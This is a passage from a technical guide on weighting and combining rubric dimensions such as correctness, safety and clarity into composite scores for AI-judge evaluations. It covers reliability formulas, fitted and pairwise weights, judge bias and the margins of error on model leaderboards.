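D widens the spread of correctness and clarity, so A's advantages on those dimensions shrink when the evaluator divides by the new standard deviations. A falls from first to third although none of its ratings have changed.

Min-max scaling, the third row, subtracts the lowest observed score and divides by the range, so every dimension runs from 0 to 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that extreme values can distort the result and that scores within a narrow interval gain influence. Among A, B and C, clarity scores differ by at most 0.4 and safety scores by 1.0, but min-max scaling gives both the same range.

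If a leaderboard restandardizes its scores whenever a model joins, this month's scores can't be compared with last month's. Paruolo and colleagues raise this problem for annual indices. The remedy is to calculate the means and standard deviations once, on a reference set of responses, and keep using them. The OECD handbook describes a similar option, measuring each score's distance from a fixed target or benchmark.

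If every dimension uses a five-point scale and the steps matter about equally to users, the evaluator can use the ratings without converting them. The evaluator needs to convert scores measured in different units, such as the percentage of tests passed and the seconds taken to respond.

### When equal weights are good enough

Rubric checklists usually weight all criteria equally, which can produce badly misleading scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One response names Paris, and another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one check for accuracy and several for style, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

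There is nevertheless a strong statistical argument for equal weights when dimensions correlate positively. Suppose that k standardized dimensions all correlate with one another at r, and that two sets of weights, u and w, each add up to 1. The correlation between the two composites is:

correlation = [r + (1 − r)Σuᵢwᵢ] / √([r + (1 − r)Σuᵢ²] × [r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ²])

As r approaches 1, the terms that involve the weights disappear and the correlation approaches 1. The table compares weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2 with two alternatives.

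| Correlation between dimensions | With equal weights | With weights 0.3/0.5/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weights also matter less when a rubric has more dimensions, if those dimensions correlate positively. *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites* (Childs, Elgie and colleagues, 2004) quotes a 1970 review in which Wang and Stanley concluded that weighting matters most with a few relatively independent variables. With many positively correlated variables, such as test questions, even two randomly weighted composites correlate almost perfectly.

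Childs and colleagues found the same in their own data. They reweighted a mathematics test taken by 1,256 students in Ontario so that multiple-choice, short-answer and extended questions contributed in ratios of 2:2:6, 3:3:4 or 1:1:8. The weighted totals correlated with the unweighted ones at 0.998, 0.996 and 0.974.

Similarly, research on hiring has found that adding up several test scores with equal weights often predicts job performance nearly as well as fitting the weights by regression. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, an error that equal weights avoid.

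The argument is weaker when ranking models on a few dimensions. Under the two sets of weights in the running example, 0.5/0.3/0.2 and 0.3/0.5/0.2, the composites of single responses would correlate at 0.97, given the standard deviations and correlations assumed above. The composites of models A, B and C correlate at −0.14. An evaluator who checked only the response-level correlation would conclude that the weights hardly matter, but the weights determine which model comes first. Even if the models' composites correlated at 0.97, two close models could change places.

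Equal weights can also make a composite less valid when one dimension is a weak predictor. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* shows that adding a second predictor with the same weight can make predictions worse than using the first alone. Suppose correctness correlates at 0.5 with users' satisfaction, conciseness correlates with it at 0.1, and the two dimensions correlate at 0.3. After standardizing, their equal-weight sum correlates with satisfaction at (0.5 + 0.1)/√2.6, or 0.37. Regression weights would keep the correlation at 0.50 by giving conciseness almost no weight.

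All of this research concerns prediction or agreement between composites, not how much an organization ought to value each dimension.

### Double counting

Weighting a rubric's items equally can give its dimensions unequal weights. If a rubric contains ten checks for correctness, four for safety and six for clarity, averaging all twenty gives the dimensions nominal weights of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. *Chapter 6 Weights* describes the same problem in an index with 27 indicators grouped under broader headings, and warns that correlated indicators may add some double counting.

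Splitting one dimension into two can change a ranking. In the running example with equal weights, B leads A by 4.033 to 4.000. Suppose the evaluator replaces clarity with readability and organization, and the judge gives each model its old clarity rating for both. With four equal weights, clarity now counts for half of the composite, though nobody decided that it should, and A leads by 4.05 to 4.00.

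The simplest way to keep the number of checks from changing a dimension's weight is to set the dimension weights first, then divide each one among that dimension's checks. Adding a fifth safety check then makes the safety score more detailed without increasing safety's weight in the composite score.

Automatic methods reduce the weight of criteria whose verdicts correlate. Yang and colleagues tested one called RRD-WU, which measures these correlations on a sample of responses. Compared with equal weights, it raised agreement with preference labels by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on all six of their benchmarks. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from RRD-WU when the criteria and verdicts stayed fixed. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the second study compared RRD-WU with importance weights from 1 to 5 that a model had already assigned, and those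 may have provided some of the same benefit.

Correlation between broad dimensions is weak evidence of double counting, because good answers may score well on several dimensions at once. Reducing weights for overlap makes more sense among checks within a dimension, where two items may reward the same sentence. This method also doesn't account for importance, so an essential check can lose weight because several trivial ones correlate with it.

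### Asking people what matters

Experts often set weights by dividing 100 tokens among the dimensions. They may divide the tokens by a vague sense of importance, but the ratio of two weights determines how much a gain on one dimension counts relative to a gain on the other. Experts can check this ratio on concrete cases. For example, a pharmacist might compare adding a missing warning, which raises one response's safety score from 3 to 4, with fixing a minor factual error, which raises another's correctness score from 3 to 4. If the pharmacist judges the first improvement to be worth twice as much, safety should have twice the weight of correctness.

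Another approach is to compare dimensions two at a time, which requires k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Ahuja suggests it for the seven dimensions of the investment-banking rubric, so each expert would make 21 comparisons. The evaluator would discard incoherent sets of answers and combine the rest with a geometric mean. Averaging can hide disagreement. If one expert considers safety four times as important as correctness and another considers it a quarter as important, the geometric mean is 1, which treats the two as equally important even though neither expert believes that. Publishing each expert's weights lets readers see the disagreement.

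Ahuja also lists methods that need no experts. Two of them are principal component analysis and entropy weighting, neither of which can justify an exchange rate between dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum with the largest variance, although Ahuja notes that this captures variance rather than importance. For models A, B and C, it would give correctness and safety weights of opposite signs, so the composite would penalize models for scoring higher on one of them. Entropy weighting gives more weight to dimensions whose scores are spread more evenly over the possible levels. It would give safety little weight in a test where nearly every response is safe, even if the few exceptions are dangerous.

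### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), a method in which a language model makes the pairwise comparisons. ICW sets separate weights for each prompt's checklist. The model receives the user's prompt, the full list of criteria and two criteria to compare, then picks the one that should carry more weight or answers that neither should. ICW runs each comparison twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and counts a preference only if both answers agree.

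The results go into a comparison matrix. The entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed number α, greater than 1, if criterion i is more important than criterion j, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 otherwise. In a perfectly consistent matrix, every entry equals the ratio of two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Real comparisons seldom fit exactly, so the method solves this equation for the largest possible value of λ:

Aw = λw

Here A is the matrix and w is the list of weights, scaled to add up to 1. If K is the number of criteria, λ equals K for a consistent matrix and is larger for any other. The consistency ratio measures the excess:

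consistency ratio = [(λ − K)/(K − 1)] / average of the same quantity for random matrices

Suppose α is 2 and the model rates correctness as more important than both safety and clarity, and safety as more important than clarity. The weights are then 0.49 for correctness, 0.31 for safety and 0.20 for clarity. λ is 3.05, and the consistency ratio is about 0.05, using the standard random average of 0.58 for three criteria. The ratio is above zero because correctness is rated twice as important as safety, and safety twice as important as clarity, which implies that correctness is four times as important as clarity, but the matrix entry for that pair is 2.

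If the model instead rates clarity as more important than correctness, the three preferences form a circle. All the weights become 1/3, λ rises to 3.5 and the consistency ratio rises to 0.43. When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the model is shown its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. ICW keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six benchmarks of response pairs, with one response in each pair labeled better. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1 made the importance comparisons. The table shows how often the response labeled better got the higher score, with half credit for ties.

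| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by GPT-4.1 | ICW | Relative gain of ICW over equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 3.1% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 5.1% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 2.8% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.8% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 1.6% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 5.8% |

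The relative gains of 1.6 to 5.8 per cent amount to 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Yang and colleagues selected α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. ICW led the best rival method on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which is small enough for tuning to matter.

The advantage over equal weights is more secure. Five models checked the criteria on six benchmarks, and ICW beat equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations. In another test on four benchmarks, every value of α from 2 upward gave higher average accuracy than RRD-WU, the strongest rival overall. Comparing the pairs in separate queries also mattered. When GPT-4.1 compared them all in one query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8 per cent, below that of equal weights.

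The comparisons rank the dimensions by importance, but the distance between the weights depends on α. Raising α from 2 to 3 in the example changes the weights from 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 to 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, without any new information about what users value. For a three-dimension composite, an organization can make the comparisons itself and state the ratios directly.

The method suits long checklists better, although the number of queries grows quickly as criteria are added. One round for 20 criteria takes 380 queries, and Yang and colleagues report an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt with GPT-4.1. They also caution that the model may lack the knowledge needed to judge importance in specialized fields such as healthcare. The benchmarks test choices between two responses, so the results don't show that ICW improves model rankings.

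### Fitting weights to preferences

An evaluator with examples of people's choices can fit the weights by regression. For pairs of responses, the usual form is logistic regression:

probability that response A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ))

Here each d records which response is better on a dimension, and b is a constant.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources, once overall and once for each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. In the main analysis, which left out two judges with severe position bias, judges who disagreed about the overall winner still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, such as factual accuracy (64.2 per cent). Still, much of the disagreement about overall winners seemed to come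 from how judges weighed the attributes.

Cao and colleagues then kept the attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to each source's labels, using three-quarters of the labelled pairs. On the remaining quarter, the reweighted scores agreed with the labels 71.97 per cent of the time on average, up from 66.48 per cent for the judges' own overall verdicts, and all 21 judges improved. One benchmark with obvious differences in style contributed a large gain, but the average improvement across the other 16 sources was 3.99 percentage points.

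They also tested whether telling a judge what to prioritize works as well. For each source, they chose the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. In one version, they listed these attributes as criteria in the judge's prompt. In the other, they used fitted weights to combine the judge's separate verdicts on each attribute.

| Judge | Original overall verdict | Six criteria in the prompt | Six fitted weights |
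|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% |

Fitted weights did better than prompting for three judges and practically tied with it for the fourth. Prompting helped every judge, but it gave no direct control over the weights. With Qwen3.5-4B, agreement with the labels improved even though the weights implied by its verdicts moved further from the target. The prompt left the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge would follow numerical weights. An evaluator who wants particular weights can apply them in a formula instead of relying on the judge to follow them.

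Weights can be fitted with fairly few labels. In a test with nine judges and three sources, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels per source. With only 32 labels, two of the four judges in the table did slightly worse than with their original verdicts.

The fitted weights also reflect the preferences behind the labels, which in this study came from people, AI models and benchmark answers. Longer responses tended to win in one source and lose in another, so a company that fits weights to public chat preferences may reward length that its own users dislike. Weights are also hard to estimate for qualities that rarely vary. If both responses are safe in nearly every labelled pair, the regression can't estimate safety's weight precisely, however much a dangerous answer would matter.

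### Choosing weights in practice

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises developers to choose a weighting method that fits the index's goals and that they can explain to their audience. For a composite of a few broad dimensions, exchange rates between the dimensions, agreed with the people who will use the models, meet both conditions. The evaluator should set these rates before seeing the models' scores, because anyone who knows the scores can pick weights that favour a particular model.

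Equal weights are a reasonable choice if those users can't say which dimension matters more. Fitted weights are a useful check on stated ones. If the experts give safety a weight of 0.5 and a regression on their choices gives it 0.1, they could review the pairs in which they chose the less safe response. They may find that the safety differences were trivial, or that they care about safety less than they said.

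After scoring the models, the evaluator can calculate the effective weights between responses and list the weighted differences between the leading models. If safety has a nominal weight of 0.5 but contributes almost nothing to those differences, the models may be equally safe, or the prompts may be too easy to expose unsafe answers. Adding harder prompts might fix the second problem, which raising the weight would leave in place.

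## Calculating the reliability of the composite

The weights also affect how much measurement error ends up in the composite score. Mosier (1943) derived a general formula for the composite's reliability in *On the reliability of a weighted composite*. The formula requires the weights, the standard deviation and reliability of each dimension, and the correlations between dimensions.

### Mosier's formula

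Each rating is the sum of a true score and an error, so the composite is a weighted sum of true scores plus a weighted sum of errors. If dimension i has standard deviation σᵢ and reliability rᵢ, its errors have a variance of σᵢ²(1 − rᵢ). Applying a weight multiplies that variance by the square of the weight, and the variances of independent errors add up. Reliability is 1 minus the share of the variance that is error:

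reliability of the composite = 1 − Σwᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − rᵢ) / σ_c²

Here σ_c² is the variance of the composite. The table uses the standard deviations from the previous section's example and an assumed reliability for each dimension.

| | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Error variance | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.192 |

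With equal weights, the squared weight cancels from the numerator and the denominator. The error variances add up to 0.492, and the variance of the summed ratings is 3.31, as before. The reliability is therefore 1 − 0.492/3.31, or 0.85. The composite is more reliable than any of its dimensions because the true scores are positively correlated, while the errors partly cancel.

With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for clarity, the reliability is also 0.85. Swapping the weights of correctness and safety lowers it to 0.83, because safety is the least reliable dimension.

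Correctness contributes the most error even though it is the most reliable dimension, because its ratings vary most. This matters when the evaluator can rerun the judge on only one dimension. If n ratings each have reliability r and their errors are independent, their average has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Mosier showed to be a special case of the general formula. Averaging three runs for safety would raise that dimension's reliability from 0.60 to 0.82 and the equal-weight composite's from 0.85 to 0.87. Averaging three runs for correctness instead would raise the composite's to 0.89.

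The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in a single response's score. It equals the composite's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With the 0.5/0.3/0.2 weights, the standard deviation is 0.67 and the standard error of measurement is 0.26 points. Two responses whose composites differ by 0.1 could easily switch order if the judge rated them again.

### Errors that correlate across dimensions

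Mosier's formula, in the form above, assumes that errors in one dimension are unrelated to errors in the others. The halo effect can violate this assumption, because one overly generous impression raises all three ratings.

Correlated errors add a term for each pair of dimensions to the error variance:

extra error variance = 2 × Σ wᵢwⱼ × (correlation between the errors) × (product of the two error standard deviations)

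If every pair of errors in the example correlates at 0.5, the three pairs add 0.476 to the summed error variance, raising it from 0.492 to 0.968, and the reliability of the equal-weight composite falls from 0.85 to 0.71. The ratings can have the same standard deviations, reliabilities and correlations whether or not their errors are correlated, so an evaluator who had only those figures would report 0.85 in both cases.

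Researchers can check the composite's reliability directly by running the whole judge twice on the same responses and correlating the two sets of composites. In the example, the correlation would be about 0.71, because it reflects any relationship between the errors within each run. Rating each dimension in a separate call may bring the correlation closer to 0.85.

Rerunning one judge reveals only errors that change from run to run. Detecting errors that the judge makes every time requires other judges or expert labels.

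### Alpha and stratified alpha

Many evaluators would use Cronbach's alpha instead, because it requires only one set of ratings. For a sum of k ratings, the formula is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the rating variances / variance of the sum)

For the three dimensions, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 1.89/3.31), or 0.64. This is lower than the true reliability in either of the cases above. Alpha estimates reliability from the correlations between parts, so it treats whatever is unique to safety as error. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a review for England's examinations regulator, explains that alpha is unbiased only if the true scores on any two parts differ by a constant. It also cites evidence that alpha is likely to be too low for a test that measures several qualities.

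An evaluator trying to increase alpha might remove safety from the composite. Alpha would rise from 0.64 to 0.74, but the composite would no longer measure safety, and its reliability would stay at 0.85 if errors were independent.

Alpha can also be much too high. In the earlier halo example, ratings of unrelated qualities correlated at 0.6 only because of the judge's general impression. For three such ratings, alpha is 0.82, but the composite's reliability is 0.09 if the impression counts as error.

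Stratified alpha avoids the first problem because safety doesn't need to correlate with correctness to count as reliable. When each dimension consists of several checks, the evaluator calculates alpha separately within each dimension and uses these alphas as the reliabilities in Mosier's formula. If correctness, safety and clarity had alphas of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70, the composite's reliability would again be 0.85.

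Halo remains a problem, however. He cites work showing that stratified alpha overestimates reliability when errors are positively correlated. A judge that answers ten clarity checks in one call may pass several of them because of the same mistake, and that agreement would inflate alpha.

### Three misleading statistics

Zhu warns against three statistics that evaluators can calculate from one judge's verdicts without correct labels. For each one, Zhu compared the value for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had applied ten-item checklists to 180 short science answers, with the value for an error-free scorer.

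The match between the two KR-20 values, described in the first section, was partly a coincidence. If the judge had made mistakes at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The judge's mistakes tended to occur together in the same responses and questions, which raised the coefficient to 0.52. An evaluator could therefore misinterpret correlated errors as greater reliability.

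The other two statistics concern pass marks. The dependability index compares the squared distances of responses' true scores from the pass mark with those of their observed scores. It runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. Livingston-Lewis accuracy does estimate such a share, but it treats the checklist as a random sample from a larger set of possible checks and counts a decision as correct if it matches the result the response would get on the whole set. The table compares both statistics with the judge's actual accuracy.

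| Pass mark, out of 10 | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability: judge / error-free | Livingston-Lewis: judge / error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

A perfect scorer should get 1.00 on a measure of judging accuracy, but here it gets between 0.54 and 0.85. At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge scores higher than the error-free labels on both statistics.

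Zhu's test used one judge and artificial answers made from prepared sentences, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other evaluations. The argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because estimating a judge's own contribution requires variation between judges, and one judge with one set of instructions provides none.

Zhu recommends measuring errors against correct labels and reporting a separate rate for each kind of mistake. Haiku marked 10.4 per cent of absent items as present and 0.1 per cent of present items as absent. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so an evaluator could rewrite those five first.

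Fixed cutoffs for reliability have a related problem. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as acceptable and low values as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that these values also depend on how much the responses differ (see the first section).

### Separating prompts, judges and repeated runs

Generalizability theory divides measurement error by source, so an evaluator can predict the effect of adding more prompts, judges or runs. Brennan shows that the theory's reliability coefficient equals stratified alpha, at 0.935, for the test with multiple-choice and written questions described in the previous section. The theory also provides the separate error variances that contribute to this coefficient.

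For a leaderboard, models are what the evaluator wants to tell apart. When every judge rates every model's response to every prompt, Anand gives the error variance of a model's average as:

error variance = σ²ₘₚ/P + σ²ₘⱼ/J + σ²ₘₚⱼ/(PJ) + σ²ₑ/(PJR)

P, J and R are the numbers of prompts, judges and runs. σ²ₘₚ reflects models doing better on some prompts than on others, and σ²ₘⱼ reflects judges favouring some models over others. The third term covers judges' preferences for particular models on particular prompts, and the last is run-to-run noise. Reliability is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

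This formula leaves out a judge's overall severity because it affects all scores equally and so doesn't change the ranking, though it still matters when a model has to reach a minimum score. In Brennan's example, counting differences in question difficulty as error lowers the coefficient from 0.935 to 0.923. Those differences don't affect a ranking either if everyone answers the same questions.

Differences in judges' severity can be the largest source of error in a score interpreted on its own. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8 per cent of the error variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Using three judges and three versions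 of the instructions, instead of one of each, was projected to cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Expanding to five versions and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

### The most reliable weights may be the wrong ones

An evaluator could also choose the weights that maximize reliability. Mosier showed that these weights are larger for dimensions that correlate strongly with the others and smaller for dimensions with a large error variance. In the running example with independent errors, the weights are about 0.46 for correctness, 0.21 for safety and 0.33 for clarity, and the composite has a reliability of 0.86. A health service that wanted a weight of 0.5 for safety would have to cut that weight by more than half to raise reliability from 0.83 to 0.86.

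Kane and Case (2004), in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, analysed this trade-off for composites of two tests. They started from a target composite, which applies the weights the user wants, and measured validity by how well the observed composite estimates it. Giving more weight to the more reliable test tends to improve reliability. It also tends to improve validity up to a point, but too much extra weight makes the composite a worse measure of the target.

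Suppose, for example, that correctness and safety scores are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, but correctness has a reliability of 0.95 and safety has a reliability of 0.50. The target is an equal-weight average of their true scores.

| Weight on correctness | Reliability of the composite | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
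| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Moving some weight to correctness helps at first because it reduces the noise that the safety ratings add to the composite. Once the weight on correctness exceeds about 0.65, the composite loses more information about safety than it gains in precision. The most reliable composite gives safety no weight and has the lowest correlation with the target.

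*On the relationship between maximal reliability and maximal validity of linear composites* (Penev and Raykov, 2006) found that the same weights maximize both reliability and validity only for congeneric tests. Congeneric tests all measure one underlying quality, though with different precision. Ten checks for clarity might be congeneric, but scores for correctness, safety and clarity generally would not be.

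Medical schools also have to choose weights when they combine exam scores. In *Differential Weighting for Subcomponent Measures of Integrated Clinical Encounter Scores* (Park, Lineberry and colleagues, 2016), 359 students from two year groups examined actors playing patients and then wrote notes on them. Faculty wanted the notes to count for 60 to 70 per cent of the score and the encounter for the rest. The composite score was most reliable when the notes counted for 40 to 50 per cent.

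This result doesn't show that the faculty were wrong, because they may have considered the notes better evidence of clinical reasoning. If so, the school could keep the faculty's weights and improve reliability by adding cases or training the people who grade the notes. Similarly, an AI evaluator who cares most about safety could keep the weight on safety and collect more reliable safety ratings.

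More data can also raise reliability without raising validity by as much. Anand reanalysed ratings of 16 summarization systems and found that increasing the data from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71. Tau stayed flat over the last four steps of that increase, which suggests that the judges agreed on something slightly different from what the experts valued.

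### The margin of error on a lead

Even a reliable response-level composite can leave the order of two models uncertain. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for clarity, Model A leads Model B by 4.06 to 4.00. Suppose that the evaluation used 200 prompts, that each model's composites have a standard deviation of 0.67, and that the two models' composites correlate at 0.5 across prompts. The variance of the difference on a single prompt is:

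0.67² + 0.67² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.67²

The standard error of the average difference is therefore 0.67/√200, or 0.047, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.09. The interval for A's lead runs from −0.03 to 0.15, so the test doesn't establish that A is better. If A's average stayed 0.06 ahead, the interval would exclude zero with about 480 prompts.

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the margin, because hard prompts lower both scores and this shared effect cancels out in the difference. With two separate sets of 200 prompts, the margin would be 0.13. An evaluator who has the individual ratings doesn't need to estimate the correlation, because subtracting B's composite from A's on each prompt and calculating the standard deviation of those differences gives the same result as using the correlation.

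Rerunning the judge would help less. At a reliability of 0.85, judge noise accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in the differences between A and B. Removing all of this noise would reduce the margin of error only to 0.08, which is still larger than the lead.

Asking each model for several answers per prompt may help more, depending on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models typically has to be 8 percentage points to be significant with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers. On MT-Bench, however, *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that regenerating answers added essentially no variance to the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For models like these, it is better to spend the budget on new prompts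 than on more answers to the same prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 200 prompts consisted of ten questions about each of 20 drugs, a model that misunderstood one drug could fail ten times for the same reason. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), correct standard errors for a model's average were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored such groups. The normal approximation used to calculate the margin can also fail when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred prompts and recommends a Bayesian method that keeps the pairing.

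Comparing more models raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, tests that weren't corrected for multiple comparisons found at least one significant difference 19 per cent of the time. In real data from six models and 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

For models A, B and C, a standard correction for three comparisons raises the margin from 0.09 to 0.11, if all pairs have the same standard error. A's lead of 0.13 over C exceeds this margin, but B's lead of 0.07 over C does not. The evaluator can say that A beats C under these weights, but can't separate B from either of them. Benchmarks with many close models often report broad groups rather than exact ranks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, recommends reading its rankings as performance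 tiers. Across ten runs of its AI judge, the confidence intervals were about as wide as the typical gaps between neighbouring models.

### Why more prompts do not remove a judge's bias

All of these margins cover random variation between prompts. If the judge systematically prefers one model's style, the measured lead is:

measured lead = true lead + judge's bias towards A − judge's bias towards B + random error

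Adding prompts reduces only the random error. Suppose B is truly better by 0.04, but the judge gives A an undeserved advantage of 0.10. With 5,000 prompts, the margin of error would fall to 0.02, and the evaluator would confidently report that A leads by 0.06. Messing found the same effect in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two responses and vote. Conventional 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items increased, because they left out variation between judges and instructions.

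The bias can be large. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and judge one another on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash led Qwen 2.5 7B, a small older model, by 2.1 to 2.7 points when GPT-5.2, Gemini or Claude was the judge. The lead was 0.6 points when Llama 3.3 70B judged. When Qwen judged, the two tied for first, although every other judge ranked Qwen last.

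Using several judges can cancel biases that differ between them. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating judges across responses, so that each response needs only one judge and every judge scores an equal share. They compared the methods at five judge calls per question, treating the ranking based on the average scores of all five judges over the full data as correct.

| Method | How often the wrong model came first |
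|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | 33% |
| All five judges on one response per question | 27% |
| Rotating judges | 20% |

Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, because the five-judge average contains the same bias. AI judges often share errors, so a panel provides less information than the same number of independent judges would. If judges' errors correlate at ρ, a panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) cites a nine-judge panel that was equivalent to about two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

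### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

In September 2026, Anand estimated how large a gap between two systems has to be before it exceeds the combined noise from prompts, judges and runs. This minimum detectable difference is:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance is the one from generalizability theory, and the factor of 2 accounts for the error in both systems' averages. The table gives results for one judge and one run on a scale from 0 to 5. The last set contains prompts that Anand selected because systems' answers to them differed widely in quality.

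| Prompt set | With 30 prompts | With the set's usual number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 prompts) |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 prompts) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 prompts) |
| Selected prompts | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 prompts) |

Going from 30 to 805 prompts reduces the noise floor on AlpacaEval 2 by less than a third, because the term for judges' preferences between models doesn't depend on the number of prompts. The selected prompts have the highest floor in points, but they also spread the systems' scores much further apart. Relative to that spread, their floor is lower than that of either MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2.

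A's lead of 0.06 on the scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 5, far below every floor in the table. Anand's floors are much larger than the margin of 0.09 calculated earlier, partly because they allow for a different judge as well as new prompts, while the margin allows only for new prompts. A company that will always use the same judge can use the smaller margin if it only wants to know which model that judge prefers, but it has to allow for the judge's preferences if it wants to claim that A is better.

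The floors are probably too high for a well-designed evaluation with current judges. They were calculated from the full panel of nine, including the weakest, and each judge gave a single overall rating under a generic rubric. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Composites of separately rated dimensions may have different floors, which an evaluator would have to measure.

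Anand also collected 60 improvements that published papers reported on scales convertible to 0–5. The median was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor. Some may still be real, since the floor is the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect, and a true improvement can be smaller. But a reader couldn't establish that from one judge's scores.

When judge calls are limited, it is best to increase the number of prompts and judges together. For MT-Bench, Anand calculated that 120 judge calls per system are best divided among 30 prompts and four judges, and 360 calls among 60 prompts and six judges. A single run was best for every number of calls examined. A rubric with three separately rated dimensions would need three times as many calls, and the best division could differ. The evaluator should therefore first run a small pilot with several judges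 to estimate the size of each source of error.

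## Testing whether the ranking survives other weights

Testing with more prompts and judges could establish that A leads B by 0.06 under weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for clarity, but not that A leads under the weights another user would choose.

An evaluator can check whether the ranking survives other weights without running the judge again. If the weights are the same for every prompt, the evaluator can recalculate every composite exactly from the models' mean ratings on each criterion. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run an online shop, reweights its leaderboard this way. It doesn't recalculate pass rates, because it set the pass marks for the original weights.

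### Dominance

The order of two models depends on the sign of the gap between their composites:

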